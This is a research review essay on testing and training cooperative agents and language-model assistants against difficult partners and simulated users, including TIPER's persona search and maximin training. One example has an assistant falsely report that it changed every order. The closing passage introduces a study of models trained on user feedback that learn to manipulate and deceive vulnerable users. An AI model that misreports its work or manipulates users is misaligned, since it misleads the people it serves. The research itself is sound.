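| Partner | Passes the threshold from the start | Remains competent throughout | Rational towards someone |
|---|---|---|---|
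| Expert who circles in the unexpected direction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot chef with a safety stop | Yes | No | Yes |
| Partner who chooses 0.9 when 1 is always available | Yes | Yes | No |
| Beginner who can reach 60% at most | No | No | No |

Beginners are the most serious omission. Suppose an agent earns nothing with a beginner who could reach 60 points with a good partner. With a weight of 4, ROTATE's simpler objective still ranks a partner with whom the agent does perfectly above this beginner. Admitting the beginner would require a threshold of 60, or a weight of 1.5. The rationality rule is even stricter, because someone who wastes even a few moves is unlikely to be a best response to anyone.

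Lowering the threshold admits more real users but also more unrealistic partners. Since no threshold is clearly right, developers could repeat the search at several thresholds and publish the highest regret at each. Readers could then see whether an agent fails only with weak partners or also with good ones.

A distracted person who cooks well for a minute and then answers the phone looks much like the robot after its safety stop. In Forced Coordination, nobody can serve soup without that person's help, so a rule that requires competence throughout the game counts against such a partner, even though a deployed agent will meet people who walk away. Knott and colleagues test a similar case by checking whether an agent takes over the work when its partner stands still.

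The robot itself is also plausible, since machines that work near people often have safety stops. An agent that shares a warehouse with such a machine should learn to keep its distance. ROTATE discourages partners like this because an agent that has just started learning will trigger the stop so often that it rarely gets a useful reward. That is a good reason to leave the robot out of early training, but not out of the final test.

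One way to include weaker partners without inviting sabotage is to limit what they can do instead of setting a minimum score. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, tried this in a game where two players land a spacecraft. One controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land it alone.

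The partners are trained to land safely but have human limitations. Each one reacts after a delay averaging 140 to 190 milliseconds, needs a short pause between actions and misses small changes in speed and tilt. The delays and sensitivity vary between partners. They make mistakes because they are slow or fail to notice something, never because they are rewarded for it.

All four types of agent in the study did worst with these limited partners, averaging about 174 to 203 points, compared with about 246 to 271 with partners from three standard training methods. Scores also varied far more among the limited partners. The standard deviation across 15 of them was over 100 points for every agent, compared with 7 to 29 for partners from the other methods. A test set built with those methods would contain little of this variation.

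It isn't yet clear how closely the limited partners resemble people. In a pilot, 20 people played the game alone, and they played more like the limited partners than like ordinary programs. But people varied much more in how long they held down the main engine's control, with a standard deviation of 171 milliseconds compared with 49. Simmons and colleagues plan to test the agents with 100 people, which will show whether scores with these partners predict scores with humans.

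Models of observed play need no explicit threshold, but they can produce only variations on the play they were trained on. Chaudhary and colleagues trained GOAT's model on games between programs, so the search may miss human habits that none of those programs had. Liang and colleagues used human games in some versions of GAMMA, but they assumed that only 20 to 50 would be available. They warn that so few games may not capture the full variety of human strategies.

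A safeguard against sabotage can also remove partners with ordinary preferences. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, a cook using one and a cook using the other can together ruin a dish beyond recovery. CoMeDi's safeguard discourages partners that lead to such situations, and it removed every partner that preferred tomatoes. When Liang and colleagues built their GAMMA model from CoMeDi's partners, it never learned to make tomato soup, and agents trained with it did badly with people in that kitchen.

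## What training for the worst partner gains and costs

Developers can also use difficult partners to train an agent. ROTATE and GOAT generate new ones as the agent improves. A simpler approach keeps a fixed set of partners and changes how often the agent practises with each. The usual method, which *ConventionPlay* describes as established, picks each partner with equal probability. Villin and colleagues instead let an opponent choose the probabilities, then compared the resulting agents with agents trained on an equal mix of the same partners.

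### A game over the training mix

The opponent, called Nature, sets each partner's weight, meaning its share of the training games, but can't change how any partner behaves. In the *maximin utility* version, the agent learns to raise its weighted average return while Nature shifts the weights to lower it. In the *minimax regret* version, Nature shifts the weights to raise the weighted average regret.

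With a finite set of partners, the best result the agent can guarantee is the same whether it commits to a policy first or sees the weights first. To prove this, Villin and colleagues treat a policy as a lottery over fixed plans. The average return is then linear in both the lottery's probabilities and the weights, so the minimax theorem of game theory applies.

It isn't enough to find the worst weights and train on those alone. In the simplified ring kitchen, the worst mix is half clockwise and half anticlockwise partners. An agent that always goes clockwise averages one half with that mix, and so does an agent that tosses a coin, so both are best responses to it. But the first scores 0 with every anticlockwise partner, while the second averages one half with everyone. The weights therefore have to keep changing in response to the agent:

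1. Start with equal weights.
2. Let the agent play with every partner and record its average return with each.
3. Lower each partner's weight in proportion to the agent's return with that partner. Then adjust the weights so that none is negative and they add up to 1.
4. Change the agent's policy slightly to raise its weighted average return.
5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose an agent earns 100 points with one partner and 0 with another, and each partner has a weight of 0.5. With a step size of 0.001, the first weight drops to 0.4 and the second stays at 0.5. Adding 0.05 to each brings the total back to 1, so the difficult partner now gets 55% of the practice. The regret version instead raises each weight in proportion to regret, which requires an estimate of the best response's return with every partner.

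### What the guarantee cost in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Villin and colleagues could calculate returns exactly. They tested the agents with the nine training strategies and with 512 new partners, each a random variation on one of the nine. In any situation, a new partner's probability of cooperating was within 25 percentage points of the original strategy's.

| Agent | Mean, training partners | Minimum, training partners | Mean, new partners | Minimum, new partners | Maximum regret, new partners |
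|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8.54 | 2.00 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Maximin utility | 7.69 | 3.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| Random actions | 7.40 | 1.50 | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

With the training partners, the maximin agent gained one point on the minimum but lost 0.85 on the mean, which left it only slightly ahead of an agent that acts at random. Training for minimax regret lowered the mean by only 0.31 points and cut the maximum regret with these partners from 4.97 to 3.79.

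The maximin agent never learned to respond to cooperation because it rarely encountered it. Its worst partner always defects, so Nature concentrated the weights on that partner. The maximin objective did not correct this, because an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 5 points in that round, already more than the guaranteed total of 3.

The agent trained for the worst partner has a maximum regret of 9.00, probably because it defects throughout its games with a copy of itself, which the researchers include among the pairings. Two copies that defect throughout each earn exactly 9 points less than two that cooperate throughout.

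Surprisingly, the maximin agent had the highest mean score with new partners, ahead of the agent trained for the mean. The payoffs may explain this. In any single round, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. Cooperating helps the agent only if it makes the partner cooperate later, and the random variations probably made the new partners respond less to what the agent had done.

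The returns in this game also count only the agent's own points. When the agent defects against a cooperator, it gets 5 points and the partner gets none, so part of its higher mean came at its partners' expense. In a cooking game where both players share the reward, an agent can't raise its score this way.

### Cooking with new partners

Villin and colleagues also trained agents in two kitchens of Collaborative Cooking, a game much like Overcooked in which the cooks make tomato soup and see only the area around them. The ten training partners had learned in small groups, and they differed in how much weight they gave other players' rewards and how averse they were to penalties. The researchers trained the test partners the same way, using a different random seed. They trained each type of agent three times and combined the results from both kitchens.

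| Agent | Mean, training partners | Minimum, training partners | Mean, new partners | Minimum, new partners | Maximum regret, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Maximin utility | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Minimax regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Self-play | 124.8 | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

With its worst new partner, the maximin agent scored the equivalent of about three soups, compared with fewer than two for the equal-weights agent. The gain in the minimum is about 3.6 times its standard error and the gain in the mean is about 2.2 times, so the gain in the minimum is better established. Both estimates come from three training runs and one set of test partners. With a third set of partners, which came with the game, the maximin agent averaged 273.8 with a minimum of 224.9, compared with 171.8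 and 106.3 for the equal-weights agent.

Here, training for the worst partner doesn't seem to have lowered the mean score, since the maximin agent led on the mean as well. But a better objective can't explain its lead with the training partners, because an exact best response to the equal mix has, by definition, the highest possible mean over those partners. The maximin agent beat the equal-weights agent by 57 points, so the equal-weights agent must have fallen well short of the best response it was meant to learn.

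The learning curves support this. In one kitchen, the equal-weights agent's score with its worst partner stayed close to zero throughout training. Villin and colleagues suggest that changing the weights works like a curriculum, giving the agent more varied experience and helping it improve more smoothly.

That is a real benefit, but longer training or a better learning algorithm might remove it. Some of the maximin agent's lead with new partners may have the same cause. The effect of the objective itself is easier to see in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where raising the minimum lowered the training mean. Researchers could separate the two effects in the kitchen by training a finished maximin agent further with equal weights. If its mean rose and its minimum fell, the guarantee had been lowering the mean, and faster learning had obscured this.

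The regret agent had the lowest maximum regret with both training and new partners, but the maximin agent beat it on every other measure in the table. Villin and colleagues suspect that their estimates of the best responses were too rough.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The maximin agent's minimum fell from 225 with its training partners to 66 with new ones. Villin and colleagues prove that some protection carries over if the new partners are similar enough to the old ones. They measure the distance between two partners by adding up the differences between the partners' action probabilities in each situation and taking the largest total. For example, a partner that always defects and one that defects 75% of the time are 0.5 apart, because the probabilities of defecting and of cooperating each differ by 0.25.

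Suppose every new partner is within a distance ε of some training partner. An agent that solves the maximin problem exactly then has a minimum with new partners above

(minimum with training partners) − εT²‖ρ‖/2

where T is the number of rounds and ‖ρ‖ is the largest payoff in one round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ε is 0.5, T is 3 and ‖ρ‖ is 5, so the deduction is 0.5 × 9 × 5/2, or 11.25. The theorem therefore promises a minimum above 3 − 11.25 = −8.25 in a game where nobody can score less than 0.

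The guarantee still fails under a more careful calculation. In each round, the new partner acts differently from the old one with a probability of at most 0.25. At most 15 points are at stake from the first round onwards, 10 from the second and 5 from the third. The possible loss is therefore 0.25 × (15 + 10 + 5), or 7.5 points, which is still more than 3.

The deduction grows with the square of the game's length because an early difference can affect everything that follows. In a 400-step game of Overcooked with at most 20 points per step, the deduction stays below one soup only if a new partner acts differently from a training partner at most about once in 160,000 steps, and no two people are that similar.

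The deduction doubles for regret, because the best response's return can change as well as the agent's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this adds 22.5 points to the maximum regret, although nobody can earn more than 15. Villin and colleagues also note that they can't guarantee a higher mean, because every new partner might resemble the worst of the training partners.

The maximin agent's minimum of 3.00 did not fall with new partners because an agent that defects until its partner first cooperates earns at least 3 points with anyone. It gets 1 point in every round if the partner never cooperates, and 5 in the first round the partner cooperates. Developers who know their task well may find similar guarantees that don't depend on how similar new partners are to old ones.

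### Risk aversion that increases effort

Maximin training considers the worst partner in the set, however unlikely. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, propose a milder form of caution that they say can improve robustness without any loss of performance. Their agent prepares for partners who behave somewhat worse than its training partner. It values a strategy x at

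min over p of [U(x, p) + KL(p, y)/τ]

Here y is the training partner's actual behaviour, p is an imagined alternative, and U(x, p) is the agent's expected score with that alternative. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p departs from y. τ sets the level of caution. When τ is near zero, the value depends only on the training partner's actual behaviour, and as τ grows, the value approaches the worst case.

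In the earlier example with agents A and B, suppose the training partner behaves like one of the first nine partners in 90% of games and like the tenth in the rest. A's ordinary average is 90. At τ = 0.01, its value drops to about 84 while B's stays at 80, so a mildly cautious developer would still choose A. At τ = 0.05, A's value drops to about 45 and B's is still 80, so a more cautious developer would choose B.

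Qu and colleagues prove two theorems about agents that share a reward but are each penalized for their own effort. The first covers games with continuous effort, where the shared reward is a concave quadratic function of total effort, each player's penalty grows with the square of their own effort, and players act somewhat randomly. Under these conditions, more caution always increases the expected shared reward, but the theorem applies only up to a limit on τ.

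In one example, two robots push an object towards a target one unit away. Each robot's loss is half the square of the remaining distance plus half the square of its own force. The table shows these losses when the amount of randomness is 1, leaving out a constant 0.75 that the randomness adds to every row.

| Caution (τ) | Average force per robot | Loss from missing the target | Cost of own effort | Total loss per robot |
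|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.100 |
| Just below 2 | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Without caution, each robot pushes too little, because its loss counts all of its own effort while the benefit is shared. A cautious robot allows for its partner pushing less, so it pushes more. At τ = 1, the extra force exactly makes up the shortfall, and each robot pushes with a force of 0.40, which minimizes the pair's loss. With more caution than that, they push too much. Caution therefore helps only because the robots push too little without it. Standard Overcooked has no penalty for walking or carrying, so the theorem doesn't apply there.

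The second theorem concerns *free-riding*, which Qu and colleagues define as the difference between the players' expected effort costs. It covers symmetric two-player games with a finite number of actions. If τ is greater than C/δ², where the constant C depends on the game and the amount of randomness, no equilibrium has more free-riding than δ. Halving the theorem's limit on free-riding therefore takes four times as much caution.

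Less free-riding doesn't always improve the team's result. In the paper's example, each player gets 1 point if at least one of them works, and a player loses 0.4 points for working. Together they earn 1.6 points if only one works and 1.2 if both do. Both working helps when strangers meet, because two agents that each expect the other to do the job earn nothing.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

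Both theorems describe agents that trained together, so Qu and colleagues tested performance with unfamiliar partners experimentally. Their method, SRPO, trains each agent with an adversary. The adversary earns reward when the agent's score falls, but loses reward for behaving differently from the agent's real teammate. ROTATE instead requires its adversaries to be competent, and GOAT restricts its adversaries with a frozen model of play.

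The first test used a small grid where players earn points for picking up onions and putting them in a pot, but lose points for each step and each collision. In all 30 ordinary training runs, one agent did the moving while the other mostly stayed put, so two idle agents from different runs achieved little when paired. SRPO's agents both worked, and they scored higher both with their own partners and with partners they had not trained with.

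Fictitious Co-Play did badly on the same task. Its practice partners came from self-play, where one player tends to do all the work, so the final agent learned to leave the work to its partner.

In a game where two players chase a third, SRPO did slightly worse than ordinary agents with its training partner but much better with new teammates and new runners. In a simulated warehouse, it delivered as much as ordinary agents with the four robots used in training, and more when the researchers increased the number to ten. In a small version of Hanabi, its scores still fell with unfamiliar partners, though less than those of ordinary agents.

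Qu and colleagues also trained small language models to solve school maths problems in pairs. Each model answered, saw the other's reasoning, and revised its answer twice. When they paired models of different sizes, SRPO raised the share of problems that both got right by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points. The largest gain was from 71% to 85%. But they trained each model only once per method, so another training run might give a different gain.

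SRPO takes about twice as long to train as the ordinary method. Its results are good evidence of better average performance with strangers, but weaker evidence about the worst stranger, because Qu and colleagues give the mean and standard deviation of cross-play scores and don't give the lowest score. The penalty also prevents the adversary from doing anything the real teammate would never do. If a teammate always circles clockwise, the agent gets no practice with one that circles the other way.

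### Risk aversion that ends cooperation

In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue that caution about returns makes cooperation harder. They study the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. In their example, each hunter gets 5 points if both hunt stag, but one who hunts stag alone gets −5. Hunting hare earns 2 points whatever the other hunter does.

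If the partner hunts stag with probability q, choosing stag yields 5q − 5(1 − q), or 10q − 5, on average. Hare always yields 2, so stag is better on average only if the partner picks it more than 70% of the time. A cautious hunter also subtracts β times the standard deviation of the payoff, which is 10√(q(1 − q)) for stag and zero for hare.

| Caution (β) | How often the partner must hunt stag |
|---|---|
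| 0 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 1 | 94% |
| Worst case only | Never enough |

The formula printed in the paper gives a much smaller increase, to 72% for β = 0.5, because it divides by the difference between the best and worst payoffs for stag one time too many. Two hunters who consider only the worst case always choose hare and earn 4 points together instead of 10. Ganguly and colleagues call the ratio of these totals, here 2.5, the price of paranoia.

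The higher threshold matters during learning, when agents still try actions at random. A partner that experiments with hare looks unreliable. If these experiments bring its rate of hunting stag below the threshold, hare becomes the better reply, and both players can end up choosing it permanently.

Ganguly and colleagues suggest being cautious about updates to the policy instead of about returns. Their method, RATTL, keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often the partner hunts stag. After the agent hunts stag, it multiplies the policy update by

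1 / (1 + β p̂(1 − p̂))

With β = 1, the update shrinks by 20% if the partner seems equally likely to choose either animal, and by 8% if the partner chooses stag 90% of the time. The agent therefore reacts less to each disappointing result when its partner is unpredictable.

They present a theorem that this lowers the threshold for cooperation, but the condition in their proof also depends on the agent's recent average reward. If updates shrink by 20%, the threshold falls from 70% to 62.5% for an agent that has been earning 5 points, but rises to 75% for one that has been earning 0. On this reading, the method helps agents maintain cooperation that already works but makes new cooperation harder to start.

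The experiments don't settle whether RATTL works. In the main one, agents with β = 1 kept hunting stag with an erratic partner, while ordinary agents did so about 63% of the time. In an appendix, agents with β = 1 dropped to about 50% when 40% of the partner's behaviour was noise, and ordinary agents stayed above 90%. The paper calls β = 1 "risk-seeking" in the first case and "risk-averse" in the second. The argument about thresholds doesn't depend on these experiments and is much stronger than the evidence for RATTL.

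### Why caution has opposite effects

The two papers are compatible because they study different kinds of teamwork. When two robots push the same object, one robot's effort can replace the other's, so an agent that expects less from its partner does more. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter can't catch the stag alone, so the same expectation leads the agent to give up on the stag.

Qu and colleagues' second theorem also allows the bad outcome, in which neither player works. Suppose work costs 0.4 points and each player gets 1 point only if both work. A very cautious player doesn't work, in case the other doesn't either. If neither works, their costs are equal and there is no free-riding, but they earn nothing.

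The effect of this caution also depends on the kitchen. In Counter Circuit, one cook can make soup alone, so a cautious agent would probably do more of the work itself. It might also ignore onions that its partner puts on the counter. In Forced Coordination, an agent at the pot needs its partner to bring onions. If moving reduced the agent's reward, enough caution could make it stop trying.

The result also depends on whose points the agent counts. If the partner hunts stag half the time, the agent itself earns 2 points on average by hunting hare and 0 by hunting stag, so an agent that counts only its own points does better with hare. But the two players together average 3.5 points if the agent hunts stag and 0.5 if it hunts hare. An agent that values both players' points should hunt stag whenever its partner does so more than 35% of the time. Sharing the reward therefore makes cooperation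 easier to sustain, although a pure worst-case rule would still choose hare.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of possible trade-offs between expected performance and robustness. Its agents are cautious about what partners might do and act somewhat randomly. In coordination games, they performed competitively in self-play and were more robust in cross-play than agents trained to reach a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

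Some researchers recommend optimism rather than caution during training. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) reverse the kind of formula that Qu and colleagues use, so that good outcomes count for more than bad ones. With a partner who hunts stag half the time, hunting stag has an average payoff of 0, but an optimism level of 0.5 raises its value to about 3.6, more than the 2 points for hare. In their experiments, optimistic agents that learned together coordinated better than ordinary ones. But an agent that keeps hunting stag with a stranger who always hunts hare loses 5 points every time.

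Limiting how much the agent may risk can contain that loss. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (2021) tests this in 100 rounds of the Stag Hunt. It reports that an agent given a small amount of "risk capital" at the start reached better joint outcomes with every type of partner except an adversary, with whom it scored marginally less than an agent given none.

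## Language-model assistants with difficult or vulnerable users

A customer and an AI assistant have to work together to exchange a shirt, because the customer knows which shirt to send back and the assistant can change the shop's records. Some customers are difficult partners because they are vague, impatient or confused. Others are in distress or short of money, and bad advice can seriously harm them.

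### How a language model plays the customer

Developers usually test these assistants by having a second language model play the customer. In τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks, this model gets written instructions about what to ask for and chats with the assistant. The assistant has to follow the company's rules and use software tools to update the company's records. An attempt succeeds only if the final records match the one correct result and the assistant has told the customer everything the task requires (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*). Software checks both conditions, so developers can run hundreds of conversations without recruiting anyone.

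Simulated customers tend to be easy to deal with. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard instructions from a later version of the benchmark. They tell the model playing the customer to stay within its scenario, give information when the assistant asks for it, and end the conversation once its request has been met. Nothing in them would make the customer misread a question, get bored or leave early. Language models also cooperate by default, probably because developers train them to be helpful.

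A model with too much freedom in this role causes other problems. It can steer the conversation or stop too early, and then nobody can tell whether the assistant or the simulated user caused a failure. A fixed script avoids this, but it can't answer unexpected questions. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) compromise by giving the simulated user a short list of questions and answers, such as which of two shirts to return. If the assistant asks about something on the list, the simulated user answers in its own words. For any other question, it leaves the decision to the assistant.

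The best assistant tested used Claude Opus 4.7 and completed 48.6% of 516 tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%, but this rose to 78.1% when the researchers gave it the missing information at the start. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding out what users want, even when those users answer every relevant question correctly.

### Repeated success with one kind of user

An assistant that completes a task once may fail on the next attempt. τ-bench therefore introduced *pass^k*, the probability that an assistant completes the same task in all k attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k is p^k, so an assistant with a 90% success rate has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

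An assistant that succeeds repeatedly with one kind of user may still fail with other kinds. In a hypothetical example, assistant A succeeds in 80% of its attempts with each of five kinds of user. Assistant B always succeeds with four of them, including the cooperative kind, and always fails with the fifth.

| | Mean over five kinds of user | Three successes in a row with a cooperative user | One success with each kind of user |
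|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant A** | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| **Assistant B** | 80% | 100% | 0% |

A developer who measures pass^3 with a cooperative user would choose B and never find out about the fifth kind. More attempts with the same user would only make B look more reliable.

In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated users who varied in personality traits such as agreeableness and anxiety. On one task, the pass rate was 50% with some personalities and 100% with others. But their customer-support experiment had only 19 conversations, so a single failure may account for much of the gap.

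### How TIPER searches for a difficult user

Researchers who write difficult personas by hand may miss the habits that trouble a particular assistant, or create a customer whom nobody could help. Xie and colleagues checked 872 conversations from τ-Trait, an earlier benchmark with adjustable user traits. In 244 of them (28%), the simulated user made an error serious enough to affect the task. If a simulated customer asks for the wrong item, for example, the assistant's failure is weak evidence of its ability.

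Xie and colleagues' own method, TIPER, searches for personas that lower an assistant's score without breaking the task. This restriction has the same purpose as the rules that stop adversarial partners in games from blocking the serving counter. The search looks for the persona p with the highest value of

R(p) = (1/N) Σ [J_i(p₀) − J_i(p)]

Here p₀ is the benchmark's default user, N is the number of tasks, and J_i(p) is the assistant's average score on task i with persona p, counting only conversations where the simulated user keeps to its goal and facts. A persona qualifies only if the simulated user does this in nearly all conversations.

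The search starts from the default user and usually runs for 15 rounds:

1. **Rewrite.** Pick a persona from the current collection and let it talk to the assistant about ten practice tasks. Another language model reads the conversations, looks for a habit that might expose a weakness, and rewrites the persona to strengthen it. The persona describes only a way of behaving, with no names, dates or order numbers, so it can work on other tasks.
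2. **Check the text.** Reject the new persona if it is unclear, contradicts the task or closely resembles an earlier one. The model gets up to eight attempts.
3. **Run it.** Keep the persona only if the assistant scores lower with it than with the old one. Then try it on a separate set of 20 or 30 tasks.
4. **Check the conversations.** Two language models read the failed conversations. If the simulated user made a severe error in more than 5% of them, reject the persona.
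5. **Keep different failures.** Drop a persona if another one lowers the score at least as much on every task and more on at least one. If more than three remain, keep the three with the lowest averages.

In the fifth step, the search can keep both a persona that makes the assistant fail only at refunds and one that makes it fail only at exchanges. When the search ends, the researchers choose the persona with the lowest average score and test it on tasks not used in the search, with three conversations per task.

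TIPER therefore selects the worst persona but still averages over tasks. Suppose an assistant completes each of ten tasks 90% of the time. One persona lowers every success rate to 70%, and another lowers the rate on one task to 0% without changing the others. The average falls by 20 points with the first persona and by 9 with the second, so the final test would use the first, even though a customer like the second could never get that one task done.

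### Results with the personas TIPER found

With GPT-5.4 as the assistant, scores fell in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points (median 16.1). The settings included airline bookings, phone support, food delivery, maths and coding. Xie and colleagues then repeated the search for seven assistants in four of these domains. Scores fell in all 28 pairs of assistant and domain, by a median of 22.9 points.

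The 95% confidence interval includes zero in 4 of the 12 settings and 8 of the 28 pairs, so some of the individual drops could be due to chance. But chance alone would be very unlikely to lower the score every time.

The difficult users also changed the ranking of the assistants. The table gives their average scores on phone-support tasks.

| Assistant | Default user | Persona found by TIPER |
|---|---|---|
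| GLM-5.2 | 95.1 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.4 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90.7 | 77.7 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 90.1 | 53.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 56.2 |
| MUSE-Glimmer | 80.9 | 49.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.8 | 44.4 |

Qwen3.7-Plus led DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 3.7 points with the default user but trailed it by 22.8 points with difficult users. Each assistant faced a persona that a search had found specifically for it, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash may be more robust, or the search may have missed its weaknesses.

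The share of tasks completed in all three attempts also fell. For GPT-5.4 on the phone-support tasks, it was 70.4% with the default user and 35.2% with the difficult one. Xie and colleagues call this share pass^3, as τ-bench does. But their pass^1 and pass^2 are the shares of tasks with at least one and at least two successes in three attempts, so those two aren't comparable with other papers' figures.

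Most of the habits that caused failures are ordinary, and customers who have them aren't trying to make the assistant fail. In the customer-service tasks, the personas often gave little information, added requests as they went along or asked for one step at a time. Assistants then tended to trust what the user said without checking it, or to act before considering every option.

Hand-written personas had weaker and less consistent effects than TIPER's. On phone-support tasks, GPT-5.4's score fell by 14.2 points with a user who kept going off topic and by 6.2 with an emotional one, compared with 25.3 with TIPER's persona. On retail tasks, its score rose by 6.2 points with the user who went off topic.

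There is good evidence that most of the failures were the assistants' fault. When people checked 150 failed conversations that the automatic judges had accepted, they found that the task had remained possible in 148 and that the assistant had made an identifiable mistake in 143.

The checks also made the search more effective. With them, GPT-5.4's performance on phone-support tasks fell by 25.3 points. It fell by 10.5 points when the researchers removed the check on conversations, and by 4.3 without the check on the persona's text. Xie and colleagues suggest that an unchecked search settles on tricks that break particular tasks and don't carry over to new ones.

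However, the size of the falls depends heavily on which model plays the user. GPT-5.4 played the user during the search. When Claude Sonnet 5 played the same persona, GPT-5.4's score as the assistant fell by only 4.9 points on phone-support tasks, and when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played it, the score fell by 4.3. A new search with either model might find a persona that lowers the score further. Still, a 25-point fall with one simulator is weak evidence that the score would fall as much with people.

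Xie and colleagues also compared the simulated users with records of human users on an index of behaviour. On airline tasks, human users scored 90.7, TIPER's difficult persona 73.1 and the default cooperative user 67.5. By this measure, the difficult persona was slightly more realistic than the default user, but neither was close to human.

### How simulated users differ from people

Seshadri and colleagues had people do the same tasks as simulated users. Each person completed four retail tasks with an assistant based on GPT-4o. The researchers recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and divided the Americans by age and by dialect, comparing white speakers of Standard American English with black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Most groups had about 40 participants.

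The researchers had first run every retail task five times with a simulated user. They chose three tasks at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), so the simulated average over the 18 tasks was 50%. The last column below gives the average absolute gap between the success rates with people and with simulated users across these six levels.

| Users | Success rate | Average gap from simulated users, in points |
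|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average almost exactly matches the result for speakers of Standard American English because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The gaps at individual levels average nearly 12 points. With all the American users, the assistant completed 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with simulated users, but only 39.0% of those with a simulated success rate of 60%.

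The study's design probably explains part of these gaps. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks in the hardest group were easier than they looked. This can't explain the differences between groups of people, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results.

The difference between the two American dialects remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were not significant. The oldest speakers of African American Vernacular English had the lowest success rate, nearly 17 points below the simulated average. That group had only 22 people, and the study tested one fairly old assistant on one kind of task. But it shows that a simulated average can be right for one group and far too high for another.

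Simulated users were also more polite than people, using words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages compared with 19.9%, and they asked questions about twice as often. Changing the model that played the user moved the assistant's success rate on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

The causes of failure also differed. The researchers judged the user alone responsible for 62.2% of 45 failed conversations with people, compared with 40.0% of 45 failed conversations with simulated users. People were ambiguous, misunderstood or carried out only part of their instructions. Some of this may reflect the experiment, because the participants were acting out somebody else's shopping problem. But real customers also forget details, and an assistant can prevent some of these failures by checking what they meant.

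### Six kinds of customer

Developers can vary simulated users by giving them different personalities. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, used six kinds of customer: cooperative, impatient and rude, distracted, anxious, terse, and sceptical. The sceptical customer haggles over everything. Each request kept the same facts, whichever customer made it.

The researchers tested 12 configurations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on retail tasks. The mean reward (the share of tasks completed) was 0.47 with the benchmark's default user and 0.27 with the six personas. Both figures are low partly because the researchers deliberately impaired four of the configurations, for example by cutting off their replies. If those four scored zero with every user, the mean for the other eight fell from about 0.70 to about 0.40. The configurations ranked in mostly the same order with the personas as with the default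 user, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

The experiment can't identify the worst kind of customer for each configuration because it had only five conversations for each combination of configuration, persona and type of task. An assistant that succeeds 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing all five. For this reason, Bodhwani and colleagues advise against relying on the score for any single combination. A worst-case test has to rely on those scores, so it needs many more conversations per persona.

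The study also found that a satisfied customer isn't evidence of a completed task. Three people read 150 conversations and rated how satisfying each one would have felt. They gave 40 a high rating, but the assistant had failed in 23 of those (57.5%), almost the same as the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%). In one conversation, a customer asked to change every pending T-shirt order. The assistant reported that it had made the changes and the customer left happy, but it had missed one order.

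A language-model judge that could see the assistant's actions did better. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations in that test. But when two assistants' success rates were within ten percentage points, it picked the worse one 31% of the time.

### Training on feedback from vulnerable users

Ratings can do more damage when developers use them for training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens if a small minority of users reward harmful answers.

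They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and trained it in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated each reply from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the model to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second.

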